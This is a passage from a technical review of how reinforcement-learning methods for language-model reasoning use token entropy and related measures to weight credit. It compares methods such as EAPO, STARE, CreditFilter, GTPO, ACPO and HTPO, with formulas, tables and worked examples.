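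Yeo and colleagues tested whether surprisal could replace entropy in their method, EAPO (Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization). EAPO gives more weight to high-entropy tokens when a response has a positive advantage and to low-entropy tokens when it has a negative one. The weights within a response can differ by up to a factor of four. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with entropy, its training reward kept improving, but with surprisal in the same formula, the reward began to fall after a few steps and eventually reached zero. They argue that this happened because surprisal doesn't distinguish rare tokens from uncertain decisions.

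Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest a more specific cause in *STARE*, where they calculate how a small update changes the entropy at a position. Reinforcing a high-surprisal token or penalising a low-surprisal one spreads probability more evenly, which raises entropy. The opposite updates reduce it. These effects cancel on average if the advantage doesn't depend on which token the policy samples.

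An entropy-based weight preserves that balance because it is the same for every token the policy might sample at a position. The surprisal version of EAPO strengthens exactly the two kinds of update that raise entropy. This may have pushed the policy towards random text, but that inference rests on a theory of single small updates.

STARE itself uses surprisal successfully, but much more gently. Only while the average entropy of the batch is below 0.3 nats, it takes the 10 percent of tokens with the highest surprisal in responses with a positive advantage and multiplies their advantage by 1.1. This is meant to stop the policy from becoming too certain during long training runs, not to estimate credit. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, STARE scored 54.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.1 and 56.1 for an improved version of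 GRPO.

When Luo and colleagues removed the entropy threshold, even a weighting multiplier of 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and multipliers of 2 or more made it diverge. With the threshold in place, multipliers from 1.05 to 1.5 all kept entropy near the target.

The collapse that Yeo and colleagues observed is weak evidence against surprisal in general, because they tested one model and one weighting formula and reported no repeat runs of the surprisal version. They saw a similar collapse when they reproduced A3PO, a method that selects tokens by their sampled probability. Yet Luo and colleagues quote a published AIME 2024 score of 37.8 for A3PO on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 34.2 for DAPO, so A3PO can evidently work under other settings.

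The evidence for STARE is also mixed. In a single run on Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhao and colleagues found that it scored 18.9 percent on AIME 2024, below DAPO's 24.4. But this comparison hardly tests surprisal weighting, because entropy was below STARE's threshold only between steps 10 and 39 of 400, and STARE was identical to DAPO for the rest of the run.

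## Where entropy finds decision points and where it misses them

When entropy is low, the forking value must also be low, but when entropy is high, the forking value can be high or low. Only experiments can show whether uncertain positions tend to be decision points, where the choice of token changes the expected reward. Researchers have looked at the words that models write at uncertain positions and altered the tokens there to see whether accuracy changes. They have also sampled continuations to measure the chance of success after each possible token, which is the only one of these methods that measures the forking value itself.

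### The words at uncertain positions

Wang and colleagues started this line of research in 2025 with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 percent of them and above 0.672 nats at only 20 percent. Therefore, 80 percent of tokens were more predictable than a coin toss, and the forking value can't exceed 0.005 for half of all tokens.

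Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times, then inspected the 100 highest and 100 lowest. The highest were often words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "unless" and "thus", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The lowest were often word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. They concluded that high-entropy tokens act as forks between lines of reasoning, while low-entropy tokens carry out a step the model has already chosen.

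The lists make this idea plausible, since a solution can change course at "wait" or "suppose". But they don't measure how much the choice of word affects the rest of the solution. "Since" and "because" are both among the high-entropy words, and a model that is evenly split between those two is only choosing how to word the same reasoning. The lists also average each word's entropy across contexts, although "suppose" may open a new approach in one response and a routine case in another.

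Training changes little about which positions are uncertain. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model with DAPO, had the final model write responses, and computed the entropy at each position under both the base and final models. After 1,360 training steps, about 87 percent of the positions in the top 20 percent by entropy under one model were also in the top 20 percent under the other. Most of what entropy detects is therefore present before reinforcement learning begins.

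### What happens when researchers alter the tokens

Wang and colleagues also tested how the sampling temperature at uncertain positions affects accuracy. The temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 evens out the probabilities and a value below 1 concentrates them on the most likely token. They used one temperature where entropy exceeded 0.672 nats and another everywhere else, then varied one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse scores than raising it at high-entropy positions.

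Part of this result is arithmetic. Where the model is nearly certain, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, but raising it can do a lot of damage. If the likely token has a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001, a temperature of 2 raises the alternative to 0.031. The low-entropy group contains four-fifths of all tokens, so even a small chance of error at each one soon spoils a long response. Uncertain positions would also tolerate extra randomness if their options were mostly interchangeable. The drop in scores at lower temperatures is better evidence that choices at uncertain positions matter, but it doesn't show how many of those positions are responsible.

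In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2027) tested how replacing a single token affects the final answer, using 50 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-3B had solved. They ranked the tokens in each response by entropy. In each trial, they replaced one token from the top or bottom 5 percent with a random token from the vocabulary and had the model regenerate everything after it. Across 2,460 trials for each group, the final answer was correct less often when the replaced token had high entropy. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the roughly 49 trials per problem in each group as independent.

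Yu and colleagues present this result as motivation for their training method, not as proof of cause and effect. A random token is rarely one the model would have considered, so the experiment measures how well the model recovers from an error rather than how much its own options differ. Still, low-entropy positions were less fragile than the others even when the researchers forced an error there, which makes it less likely that they seem unimportant only because the model rarely goes wrong at them.

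Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked instead at the tokens that reinforcement learning changes. They compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model answered 500 mathematics problems, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers recorded which token the trained version ranked first after the same text.

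| Base model and training algorithm | Positions where the first choice changed to another of the base model's top five | Base-model entropy there, relative to unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 12.6 times |

The trained version's choice was usually the base model's second or third most probable token. It fell outside the top five at 0.01 to 0.12 percent of positions. Akgül and colleagues therefore describe reinforcement learning as "sparse policy selection", meaning that the model learns to choose options that were already likely at a small number of uncertain points, instead of acquiring new abilities.

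The high entropy at these points is partly expected, because any training that shifted probabilities slightly would change the most likely token mainly at uncertain positions, whether or not those positions mattered. A small shift can reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but not of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

Akgül and colleagues then tested whether these few changes explain the trained model's higher accuracy. While the base model wrote its response, they replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two disagreed. The base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model, which was guaranteed because these replacements produce the same response the trained model would have written itself. When they inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens instead, accuracy did not improve and often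 fell.

A more informative test used the trained model's first choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, which affected between 1.2 and 8.3 percent of tokens. Accuracy equalled the trained model's for one pair of models, came close for another, and rose well above the base model's for the remaining two. Much of what these models gained from training therefore lies in their choices at uncertain positions. However, entropy only located those positions, and the trained model still had to supply the right tokens.

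### What continuations show about success

Zhao and colleagues measured the forking value directly on Qwen3-8B-Base, using mathematics problems. At a chosen position, they branched on the token the policy had written and its three most probable alternatives, and had the policy complete each branch eight times. They did this at 24 positions in each of 294 correct and 672 incorrect responses, sampling the most uncertain positions more densely.

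When positions were ranked by entropy within each response, the top 10 percent held half of the total forking value in correct responses, and the top 20 percent held 68 percent. In incorrect responses, the top 20 percent held 63 percent. Entropy is therefore a useful guide to where the policy's choices affect success, at least for this model, but about a third of the forking value lies outside the top 20 percent.

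At the most uncertain 2.5 percent of positions, four tokens covered only 69 percent of the probability in correct responses and 48 percent in incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a finer measurement on 400 correct and 400 incorrect responses, using up to six leading tokens and two draws from the remaining probability, with 48 completions of each. The top 20 percent of positions now held 62 percent of the forking value in correct responses and 82 percent in incorrect ones.

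The finer measurement also showed that the fork consequence, which reflects how much the options' chances of success differ, is largest at the very top of the ranking. In the top 0.25 percent of positions, or about two tokens per response, it was six times its average over positions ranked between 2.5 and 20 percent. In correct responses, two different tokens drawn at the same top position typically led to chances of success about 14 percentage points apart, compared with about 6 points in the lower range.

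The averages that Zhao and colleagues published for correct responses also show the share of forking value in each part of the ranking. The last column below is the square root of the average forking value, which is how much one sampled token typically changes the chance of success.

| Entropy rank within the response | Share of positions | Share of forking value | Typical change in chance of success |
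|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.25% | 6.5% | 9.1 points |
| 0.25% to 2.5% | 2.25% | 18.1% | 5.0 points |
| 2.5% to 20% | 17.5% | 37.6% | 2.6 points |
| Remaining 80% | 80% | 37.8% | 1.2 points |

Most high-entropy positions therefore matter only slightly on average. A typical change of 2.6 points could mean that every position has a small effect, or that a few have a large effect and the rest have none. The figures for the remaining 80 percent are also imprecise, because more than half of that group's forking value comes from positions ranked between 30 and 40 percent, where the 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.0001 to 0.0016.

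Some of the concentration follows from the way the positions are ranked. Forking value is fork probability times fork consequence, and higher-entropy positions have a higher fork probability almost by definition. Fork consequence had to be measured, and it was roughly level across most of the ranking and rose at the top. If high-entropy positions were mostly harmless choices of wording, the consequence would have been lower there and could have cancelled out the higher fork probability.

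Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement on six other Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fork probability fell roughly exponentially with entropy rank in all seven. It halved over every 7 to 11 percent of the ranking in the Qwen models and every 27 percent in the Llama model, so uncertainty was spread over many more positions in the Llama model.

With only 60 to 120 responses per model, the forking values were too noisy to show whether other models have the same concentration. The average forking value was higher in the top 10 percent of positions than in the next 30 percent in six of the seven models. The exception was the post-trained Qwen3-8B, with averages of 0.00031 and 0.00034. These results agree in direction with the base model's, but the evidence for the sixfold peak in consequence comes from only one model.

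### Interchangeable wording

Entropy is most obviously misleading when the model is making a harmless choice of wording. Yu and colleagues show the entropy of each token in the opening of a response from Qwen2.5-3B, which includes the phrase "we will solve the given equations". The two highest-entropy tokens in the passage are "will", at 1.66 nats, and "solve", at 1.73, both far above the threshold that Wang and colleagues used for forks. But the likely alternatives, such as "we need to solve" or "we can start with", would probably lead to the same calculation. Yu and colleagues caution that a high-entropy token need not be a branch point in the reasoning.

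Zhao and colleagues suspect that this problem grows when a policy becomes very uncertain during training. They suggest that many high-entropy tokens are then choices between interchangeable wordings, so ranking tokens by entropy would no longer find the decision points. They base this hypothesis on how their training runs behaved, and their measurements with continuations cover only models before that training.

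Entropy also reduces a whole distribution to one number. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different distributions can therefore have the same entropy. For example, a policy has an entropy of 0.69 nats whether it is evenly split between two tokens or gives one token a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among 40 others. But the fork probability is 0.50 for the even split and only 0.19 for the second distribution, so the largest possible forking values are 0.25 and less than 0.10, respectively. Fork probability avoids this error, but like entropy, it doesn't account for whether the options are synonyms.

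Feng and colleagues select tokens by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each position, they compare the policy's next-token distribution with the average distribution at the same position in the other responses to the prompt, and they keep the 10 percent of tokens with the largest divergence. In a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the selected tokens were split almost evenly between high and low entropy, with ratios of 1.03 and 0.99 on two sets of mathematics problems. A filter that kept only high-entropy tokens would therefore have discarded about half of them.

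This shows that the two methods disagree, but not that entropy missed decision points. The 200th token of one response may belong to a calculation while the 200th token of another belongs to a sentence of explanation. A perfectly predictable digit can then look distinctive only because the other responses have a different kind of text at that position. Feng and colleagues did not sample continuations to check whether the tokens they identified affected success. Where the policy was nearly certain, the limit on forking value means that those tokens can't have affected success much on average.

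### Uncertainty after an error

A policy can also become uncertain when little is left to decide. In Zhao and colleagues' first measurement, entropy at the top 2.5 percent of positions averaged 3.65 nats in incorrect responses and 2.49 in correct ones, but the forking value there was much lower in incorrect responses (0.0011 compared with 0.0039). At the remaining positions, the fork consequence in incorrect responses was about a third of that in correct ones.

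If an early mistake leaves the policy almost no chance of success, the tokens after it have almost no forking value, even if their entropy is high because the mistake led to an unfamiliar expression that the policy could continue in dozens of ways. The high entropy would be a symptom of the mistake, and the token that caused the mistake might have had lower entropy than the tokens after it.

However, the comparison doesn't prove that errors are the cause. Harder problems produce more incorrect responses, and they may also raise entropy and lower the chance of success from the start. Separating these explanations would require comparing positions before and after a known error in the same response.

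Whether a method ranks tokens within each response or across many responses affects which tokens it selects. Entropy averaged 0.76 nats at positions ranked between 15 and 20 percent in correct responses, and 0.70 nats at positions ranked between 30 and 40 percent in incorrect ones. A single threshold near 0.7 nats would therefore select about twice as large a share of the tokens in incorrect responses, although the choices there have less effect on success.

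### Short actions in agent tasks

The evidence so far comes from mathematics, where the model only has to write a solution. An agent also acts on an environment, and its actions are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to play puzzle games and shop in a simulated online store. Actions made up 3 to 15 percent of the tokens the agents wrote. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, reasoning made up 96 percent of the tokens written by a 3-billion-parameter model.

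Because there are so few action tokens, an entropy filter selects mostly reasoning tokens. Even if every action token in those Sokoban responses were among the 20 percent with the highest entropy, reasoning tokens would still make up four-fifths of the selection.

He and colleagues measured uncertainty with *token energy* instead of entropy. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit that a fixed reference model gives to token $x$ at position $t$, the energy is

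$$E_t=-\ln\sum_x e^{z_t(x)}.$$

They treat higher energy as greater uncertainty. Unlike entropy, energy depends on the absolute size of the logits. Adding the same positive number to every logit lowers the energy but leaves the probabilities, and so the entropy, unchanged. Energy can therefore carry information that the probabilities lack, though it isn't obvious that this information always concerns uncertainty.

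For each Sokoban prompt, the agent played several games, and He and colleagues calculated the variance of the rewards. The average energy of the action tokens had a rank correlation of 0.537 with this variance. For reasoning tokens, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the useful training signal is concentrated in the actions.

The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares prompts and not the tokens within a response. It shows that energy at action tokens helps predict which prompts have mixed outcomes. An action can also decide the game without having much credit of its own. If the agent's reasoning ends with "so I should push the box right", the action "right" is almost certain to follow, and the credit belongs to the reasoning. Sampling continuations from both the reasoning and the action would show how the credit divides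 between them.

Some evidence suggests that entropy is also a weak guide within the actions. In the online store, He and colleagues varied the signal used to weight action tokens during training. The agent bought an item that matched its instructions in 36.7 percent of cases with energy, 30.9 percent with entropy, and 29.7 percent with equal weights, so entropy helped very little for this one model and task.

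Search agents illustrate a different problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, studied agents that search Wikipedia over several turns before answering a question. They counted a search as successful if the retrieved text contained an accepted answer. Of the search tokens up to the first successful search, 38 to 51 percent were in responses that ended in a wrong answer.

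The successful searches probably helped. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with uniform credit, 66 percent of responses with a successful search ended in a correct answer. The averages that Liu and colleagues report imply about 17 percent for the other responses, although easier questions may explain part of the gap. Uniform credit nevertheless penalises a good search whenever the final answer is wrong. If the agent was uncertain about its search terms, a weight that grows with entropy increases the penalty on those terms, even though they found the answer.

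A model can also have low entropy when it writes the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that confidently writes the wrong year, where an entropy-based weight would shrink the penalty. When their method strengthens a penalty, it therefore favours tokens that had low entropy and were clearly more probable than the next most likely token.

The severity of this miss depends on what the policy usually writes. If it almost always gives the same wrong year, its chance of success was already close to zero before that token, so the year itself has almost no credit. The failure then comes from an earlier choice or a gap in the model's knowledge. If the wrong year is a rare slip, like the miscopied digit, it has a large negative credit that entropy can't reveal.

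## Ways of turning entropy into token weights

Methods use entropy to change each token's advantage, either by multiplying the response's advantage by an entropy-based token weight or by adding a term to the reward or the advantage. When a response fails, some methods put more of the penalty on high-entropy tokens, while others put more on low-entropy ones.

### A mask and a window

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* introduced the best-known design, a mask that trains only on the most uncertain tokens. It computes the entropy of every token in a batch and finds the threshold $\tau$ that 20 percent of them reach. The weight of token $t$ in response $i$ is

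$$w_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_{i,t}\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{if } H_{i,t}<\tau.\end{cases}$$

Tokens with a weight of 1 keep the full advantage, and the rest are excluded from the update. According to Zhao and colleagues, the released training script computes a new threshold for every 32 responses at each update and averages the loss over the tokens it keeps.

Their own method, CreditFilter, replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual decline. It sorts the tokens of each response from most to least uncertain. A token with rank $r$ in a response of $T$ tokens gets $q=r/T$, which is close to 0 for the most uncertain token and 1 for the least. The window is

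$$k(q)=\max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The width $\lambda$ is the share of the ranking over which the weight halves. It is 0.10 for correct responses and 0.14 for incorrect ones, roughly matching how fast the fork probability falls in Qwen3-8B-Base. The floor $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for responses with a positive advantage and 0 for the others. Without the floor, the smaller width would give correct responses an average weight of 0.144, compared with 0.200 for incorrect ones. The floor raises the average for correct responses to 0.196.

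Suppose the policy answers the train problem with "First add one hour, then 35 minutes: 16:15", which is ten tokens if a clock time counts as one. The entropies below are invented. The mask's threshold is 0.672 nats, the value that Wang and colleagues measured. The last column shows the weights the window would give a wrong response with the same entropies.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | Rank | Mask | Window, correct | Window, incorrect |
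|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| add | 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| one | 1.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| hour | 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| , | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| then | 0.30 | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 0.10 | 7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| minutes | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| : | 0.20 | 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 16:15 | 0.02 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

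If the response's advantage is +1.5, the mask gives +1.5 to three tokens and zero to the other seven. The window gives +0.75 to "First", +0.375 to "one" and +0.15 to "minutes". The lower total hardly matters because the optimizer, Adam, divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, which cancels any constant factor. The ratios between weights do matter, and "First" has five times the weight of "minutes" in the correct response but 86 times its weight in the incorrect one.

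Zhao and colleagues scored how closely the shape of several sets of weights matched the forking values they had measured along the ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. The window scored 0.61 for correct responses and 0.64 for incorrect ones. Keeping the top 20 percent of each response scored 0.40 and 0.51, and uniform weights scored 0.21 and 0.16. Tripling the weight of the top 0.25 percent, where the fork consequence peaks, would have raised both of the window's scores to 0.79, but CreditFilter does not include this change.

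The full weight includes two safeguards:

$$w_{i,t}=g_i\,\big[(1-m)+m\,k(q_{i,t})\big].$$

For responses with a positive advantage, $g_i$ is the share of the group that failed. For all others, it is 1. When 15 of 16 responses are correct, $g_i$ reduces the credit of each correct response to a sixteenth, so the update for that prompt depends mainly on the one failure. The factor $m$ returns the method to uniform credit when the policy becomes very uncertain. It falls from 1 to 0 as the batch's average entropy rises from 1.5 to 3 nats. At 2.25 nats, $m$ is 0.5, and the weights of "First" and "minutes" in the correct response move closer together, to 0.75 and 0.55 before multiplying by $g_i$.

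A fixed width can become outdated during training. In one run, the best-fitting width roughly doubled to 0.34 for incorrect responses and halved to about 0.05 for correct ones. A variant called CreditFilter-D therefore re-estimates both widths at every step.

### Adding to the reward or the advantage

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, change the reward before computing the advantage. Their token-level method, GTPO (Group Token Policy Optimization), compares tokens at the same position in different responses to a prompt. Let $\overline{H}_t$ be the average entropy at position $t$ over the correct responses that are long enough to reach it. Let $\overline{(1/H)}_t$ be the average of $1/H$ at that position over the incorrect ones. The rewards for a token in a correct and an incorrect response are then

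$$\tilde r^{+}_{i,t}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2\,\frac{H_{i,t}}{\overline{H}_t},\qquad \tilde r^{-}_{j,t}=-\alpha_1-\alpha_2\,\frac{1/H_{j,t}}{\overline{(1/H)}_t}.$$

The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the ordinary reward and the entropy term. Suppose both are 0.5, and two correct responses have entropies of 1.40 and 0.20 nats at their first token. The average entropy is 0.80, so the two tokens get rewards of 1.375 and 0.625. In two incorrect responses with the same entropies, they would get −0.625 and −1.375. GTPO therefore gives high-entropy tokens a larger reward in correct responses and a smaller penalty in incorrect ones.

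The comparison has a drawback on hard problems. If only one response in the group is correct, its entropy always equals the average, so GTPO gives all its tokens the same reward. These rare successes matter most for training the policy.

GTPO next subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which can give a token in a correct response a negative advantage. Tokens in incorrect responses have $\tilde r^{+} = 0$. If the mean includes those zeros and three of four equally long responses are correct, the mean is 0.75. With the same constants, a nearly certain token in a correct response has a reward close to 0.5, so its advantage is negative and the update makes it less probable even though the response was correct.

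ERPO, from Yu and colleagues, uses entropy to decide where to apply a separate correction. It has five steps:

1. Standardize each token's entropy against all responses to the same prompt, and convert it into a gate between 0.01 and 1: $W_{i,t}=0.01+0.99\,\sigma\big(\gamma\,(H_{i,t}-\mu_H)/s_H\big)$. Here $\mu_H$ and $s_H$ are the mean and standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the gate opens.
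2. Compute how far training has changed the probability of the sampled token, as the log ratio between the policy and a frozen reference model: $\ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$.
3. Divide the responses into stages by relative position, and standardize the log ratios within each stage to get $\tilde s_{i,t}$.
4. Multiply the gate, the sign of the response's advantage and $\tilde s_{i,t}$, then rescale the products across the batch to a fixed spread. The result is the correction $\Psi_{i,t}$.
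5. Add the correction to the advantage, and standardize the sum over all responses to the prompt: $\hat A_{i,t}=\mathrm{Norm}(A_i+\eta\Psi_{i,t})$, where $\eta$ sets the correction's strength.

In a correct response, a token gains credit if training has raised its probability more than it has raised the probability of other tokens at the same stage, and loses credit if training has raised it less. In an incorrect response, these adjustments are reversed. Entropy determines only their size.

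The log ratio reflects what earlier updates did and, as Yu and colleagues note, does not measure whether a token is correct. ERPO may therefore strengthen a change that accompanied success without causing it. Because of the rescaling in step 4, even a slight drift from the reference model can produce a sizeable correction. As in GTPO, the correction can reverse the sign of the advantage. For example, a correction of −0.7 turns an advantage of +0.5 into −0.2 before the final standardization.

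Multiplying a token's advantage by a non-negative weight can't reverse its sign, and an advantage of zero stays zero. Adding a term can reverse the sign, but this is useful only if the term carries information about whether the token helped. Entropy doesn't carry that information, so when an entropy bonus alone reverses a sign, the outcome doesn't support the reversal.

Some additive methods prevent reversals by capping the added term. One is Entropy-Aware Policy Optimization, from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Credit Assignment in RLVR*. Its abbreviation, EAPO, is the same as that of Yeo and colleagues' Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization, but the two methods treat failed responses in opposite ways. If $z_{i,t}$ is a token's entropy standardized within the group, the version from He and colleagues computes

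$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(z_{i,t},-\frac{|A_i|}{2},\frac{|A_i|}{2}\right),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

The clip keeps the added term within half the size of the advantage, so the formula is equivalent to multiplying the advantage by a weight between $1-\alpha/2$ and $1+\alpha/2$, or between 0.5 and 1.5 at full strength ($\alpha=1$). The weight depends on the size of the advantage as well as the token's entropy. In a response with an advantage of −0.5, a token reaches the maximum weight when its entropy is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.75 when the advantage is +1.5.

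### Ranking within a response or across a batch

Another difference is that the mask ranks tokens across the whole batch, while the window compares tokens only within a response. The mask therefore moves credit between responses as well as within them. If the other responses in the batch were more uncertain and the mask's threshold rose to 1.5 nats, the mask would discard all ten tokens of the train response, but the window's weights would stay the same. Zhao and colleagues object that a batch-wide ranking can drop a concise, confident, correct response altogether and keep most of a long, uncertain, incorrect one.

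One argument for ranking tokens within each response is that the total forking value depends on the prompt's success rate, not on how uncertain the wording is. If each token's weight were its fork probability, a response's total weight would depend on its length and average uncertainty, and that average can change tenfold during training. Ranking always gives two responses of the same length and outcome the same total weight. The ranking also stays the same if entropy is replaced with any measure that puts the tokens in the same order. But the total forking value is fixed only on average over a prompt's responses, so a response with more real decisions than usual would deserve more weight than the ranking gives it.

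A ranking also ignores the absolute size of the entropies. If every entropy in the table were 100 times smaller, the window would assign the same weights. "First" would still get the largest weight, even though its entropy would be 0.014 nats and its forking value at most 0.007. The harm is limited because updates barely change the probabilities of tokens that were already almost certain.

The EAPO of Yeo and colleagues combines the two approaches. It measures entropy on a scale shared by the whole batch, then makes the weights average 1 within each response. With $Q_{10}$ and $Q_{90}$ as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the batch's entropies, the formulas are

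$$h_{i,t}=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_{i,t}-Q_{10}}{Q_{90}-Q_{10}},0,1\right),\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{e^{\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,h_{i,t}}}{\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_u e^{\kappa\,\mathrm{sign}(A_i)\,h_{i,u}}}.$$

The default $\kappa$ is $\ln 4$, so weights within a response can differ by up to a factor of four. The batch's percentiles affect how unequal the weights are, but they can't move credit between responses.

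### The dispute over failed responses

Most of these methods give more credit to uncertain tokens in successful responses, but they treat failures differently. If the ten-token response had ended in "16:05", an error the policy makes about three times in 1,000, the penalty at four of its tokens would be multiplied by the weights in the table. The weights for He and colleagues' method are calculated at full strength, with an advantage of −0.5 and the mean and standard deviation of these ten tokens. Those for Yeo and colleagues' method are calculated with batch percentiles of 0 and 1 nat.

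| Token | Entropy (nats) | 20% mask | CreditFilter | EAPO, He and colleagues | EAPO, Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.40 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| , | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| minutes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 16:05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.49 |

Only the last column heavily penalises the actual mistake, but it penalises "minutes", which didn't contribute to the error, just as heavily because entropy doesn't distinguish between the two.

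#### The case for penalising confident tokens

Tan and colleagues design GTPO's penalty to preserve exploration. They assume that high entropy marks points where the policy is exploring alternatives, and that a low-entropy token in a failed response is a confident mistake. They therefore apply the penalty mainly to confident tokens, so that the policy becomes less certain when it is wrong. The second assumption is the weak point, since most confident tokens in a failed response may be routine and correct, like "minutes".

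Xie, You and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, reach the same conclusion from the timing of errors. Their method, Asymmetric Credit Policy Optimization, measures uncertainty by $\delta=1-\pi_{\max}$, where $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the policy's most likely token. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to token credit $\delta_t$.) Unlike entropy, it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the vocabulary. The advantage is in effect multiplied by

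$$3\delta \ \text{ if } A_i>0,\qquad 3(1-\delta)\ \text{ if } A_i\le 0.$$

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.3 after a success and 2.7 after a failure. If it has a probability of 0.4, the multipliers are 1.8 and 1.2.

ACPO reaches these multipliers indirectly when the policy samples its most likely token. In a successful response, the written multiplier is $2+\delta$, but the gradient also passes through $\delta$. Raising the token's probability lowers $\delta$, which adds an opposing term of $2(1-\delta)$ at the start of an update, so the net multiplier is $2+\delta-2(1-\delta)=3\delta$. In a failed response, the written multiplier is $1-\delta$ and the two terms have the same sign, so the net multiplier is almost exactly $3(1-\delta)$. For any other sampled token, ACPO uses $3\delta$ or $3(1-\delta)$ directly as a constant.

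Xie and colleagues argue for penalising confident tokens more heavily in failed responses. They assume that a failed response contains a first error, that the text after it is a consequence of that error, and that the policy becomes more uncertain once it has gone off course. Many of the uncertain tokens would therefore come after the error rather than cause it, so penalising them would blame the wrong tokens.

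To test the premise about uncertainty, the researchers had Qwen3-8B-Base answer 60 AIME problems eight times each. They dropped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, along with failures caused solely by the length limit, which left 8 problems and 64 responses. Two language models proposed where the first substantive error occurred in each incorrect response, and a human reviewer verified the location. The researchers then paired correct and incorrect responses to the same problem and matched each error with the corresponding part of the correct response.

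Across 91 pairs, entropy was similar before the error. Afterwards it rose in the incorrect responses and stayed comparatively stable in the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues' measurements did not include this before-and-after comparison. This result makes it less likely that harder problems alone explain the high entropy of failed responses. But the study is small. The pairs share responses and come from only eight problems, and the researchers measured entropy but not the chance of success.

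Even under ACPO, the penalty has little effect on the most confident choices and most effect where the policy is moderately uncertain. As with any update, the average change in the sampled token's logit also scales with the fork probability. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p \ge 1/2$ and $1-p$, the product of the penalty's weight and the fork probability is proportional to $2p^2(1-p)$. That expression equals 0.02 at $p=0.99$ and 0.25 at an even split, and it peaks at 0.30 when $p=2/3$.

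#### The case for penalising uncertain tokens

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, argue that most tokens in a failed response are neutral or correct and a few caused the failure. In their view, the neutral tokens tend to have low entropy because they carry out steps the policy has already chosen. High-entropy tokens change the direction of the reasoning, so they are more likely to be the cause and should receive a heavier penalty. They don't consider uncertainty that arises after the error.

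HTPO (Hierarchical Token-level Objective Control Policy Optimization) applies this penalty by changing the clipping rule. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and let $\epsilon=0.2$. In a failed response, the gradient of the token's log probability is multiplied by

$$\begin{cases}\rho A_i & \text{if } \rho\ge 1-\epsilon,\\ (1-\epsilon)A_i & \text{if } \rho<1-\epsilon \text{ and the token is in the response's top 20 percent by entropy},\\ 0 & \text{if } \rho<1-\epsilon \text{ otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

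DAPO stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen by more than 20 percent, but HTPO continues if the token was uncertain. HTPO makes four updates on each set of sampled responses. At the first update, no token's probability has changed yet ($\rho = 1$), so the penalties are the same as DAPO's. The extra penalty applies only at later updates, to uncertain tokens whose probability has already fallen by more than 20 percent.

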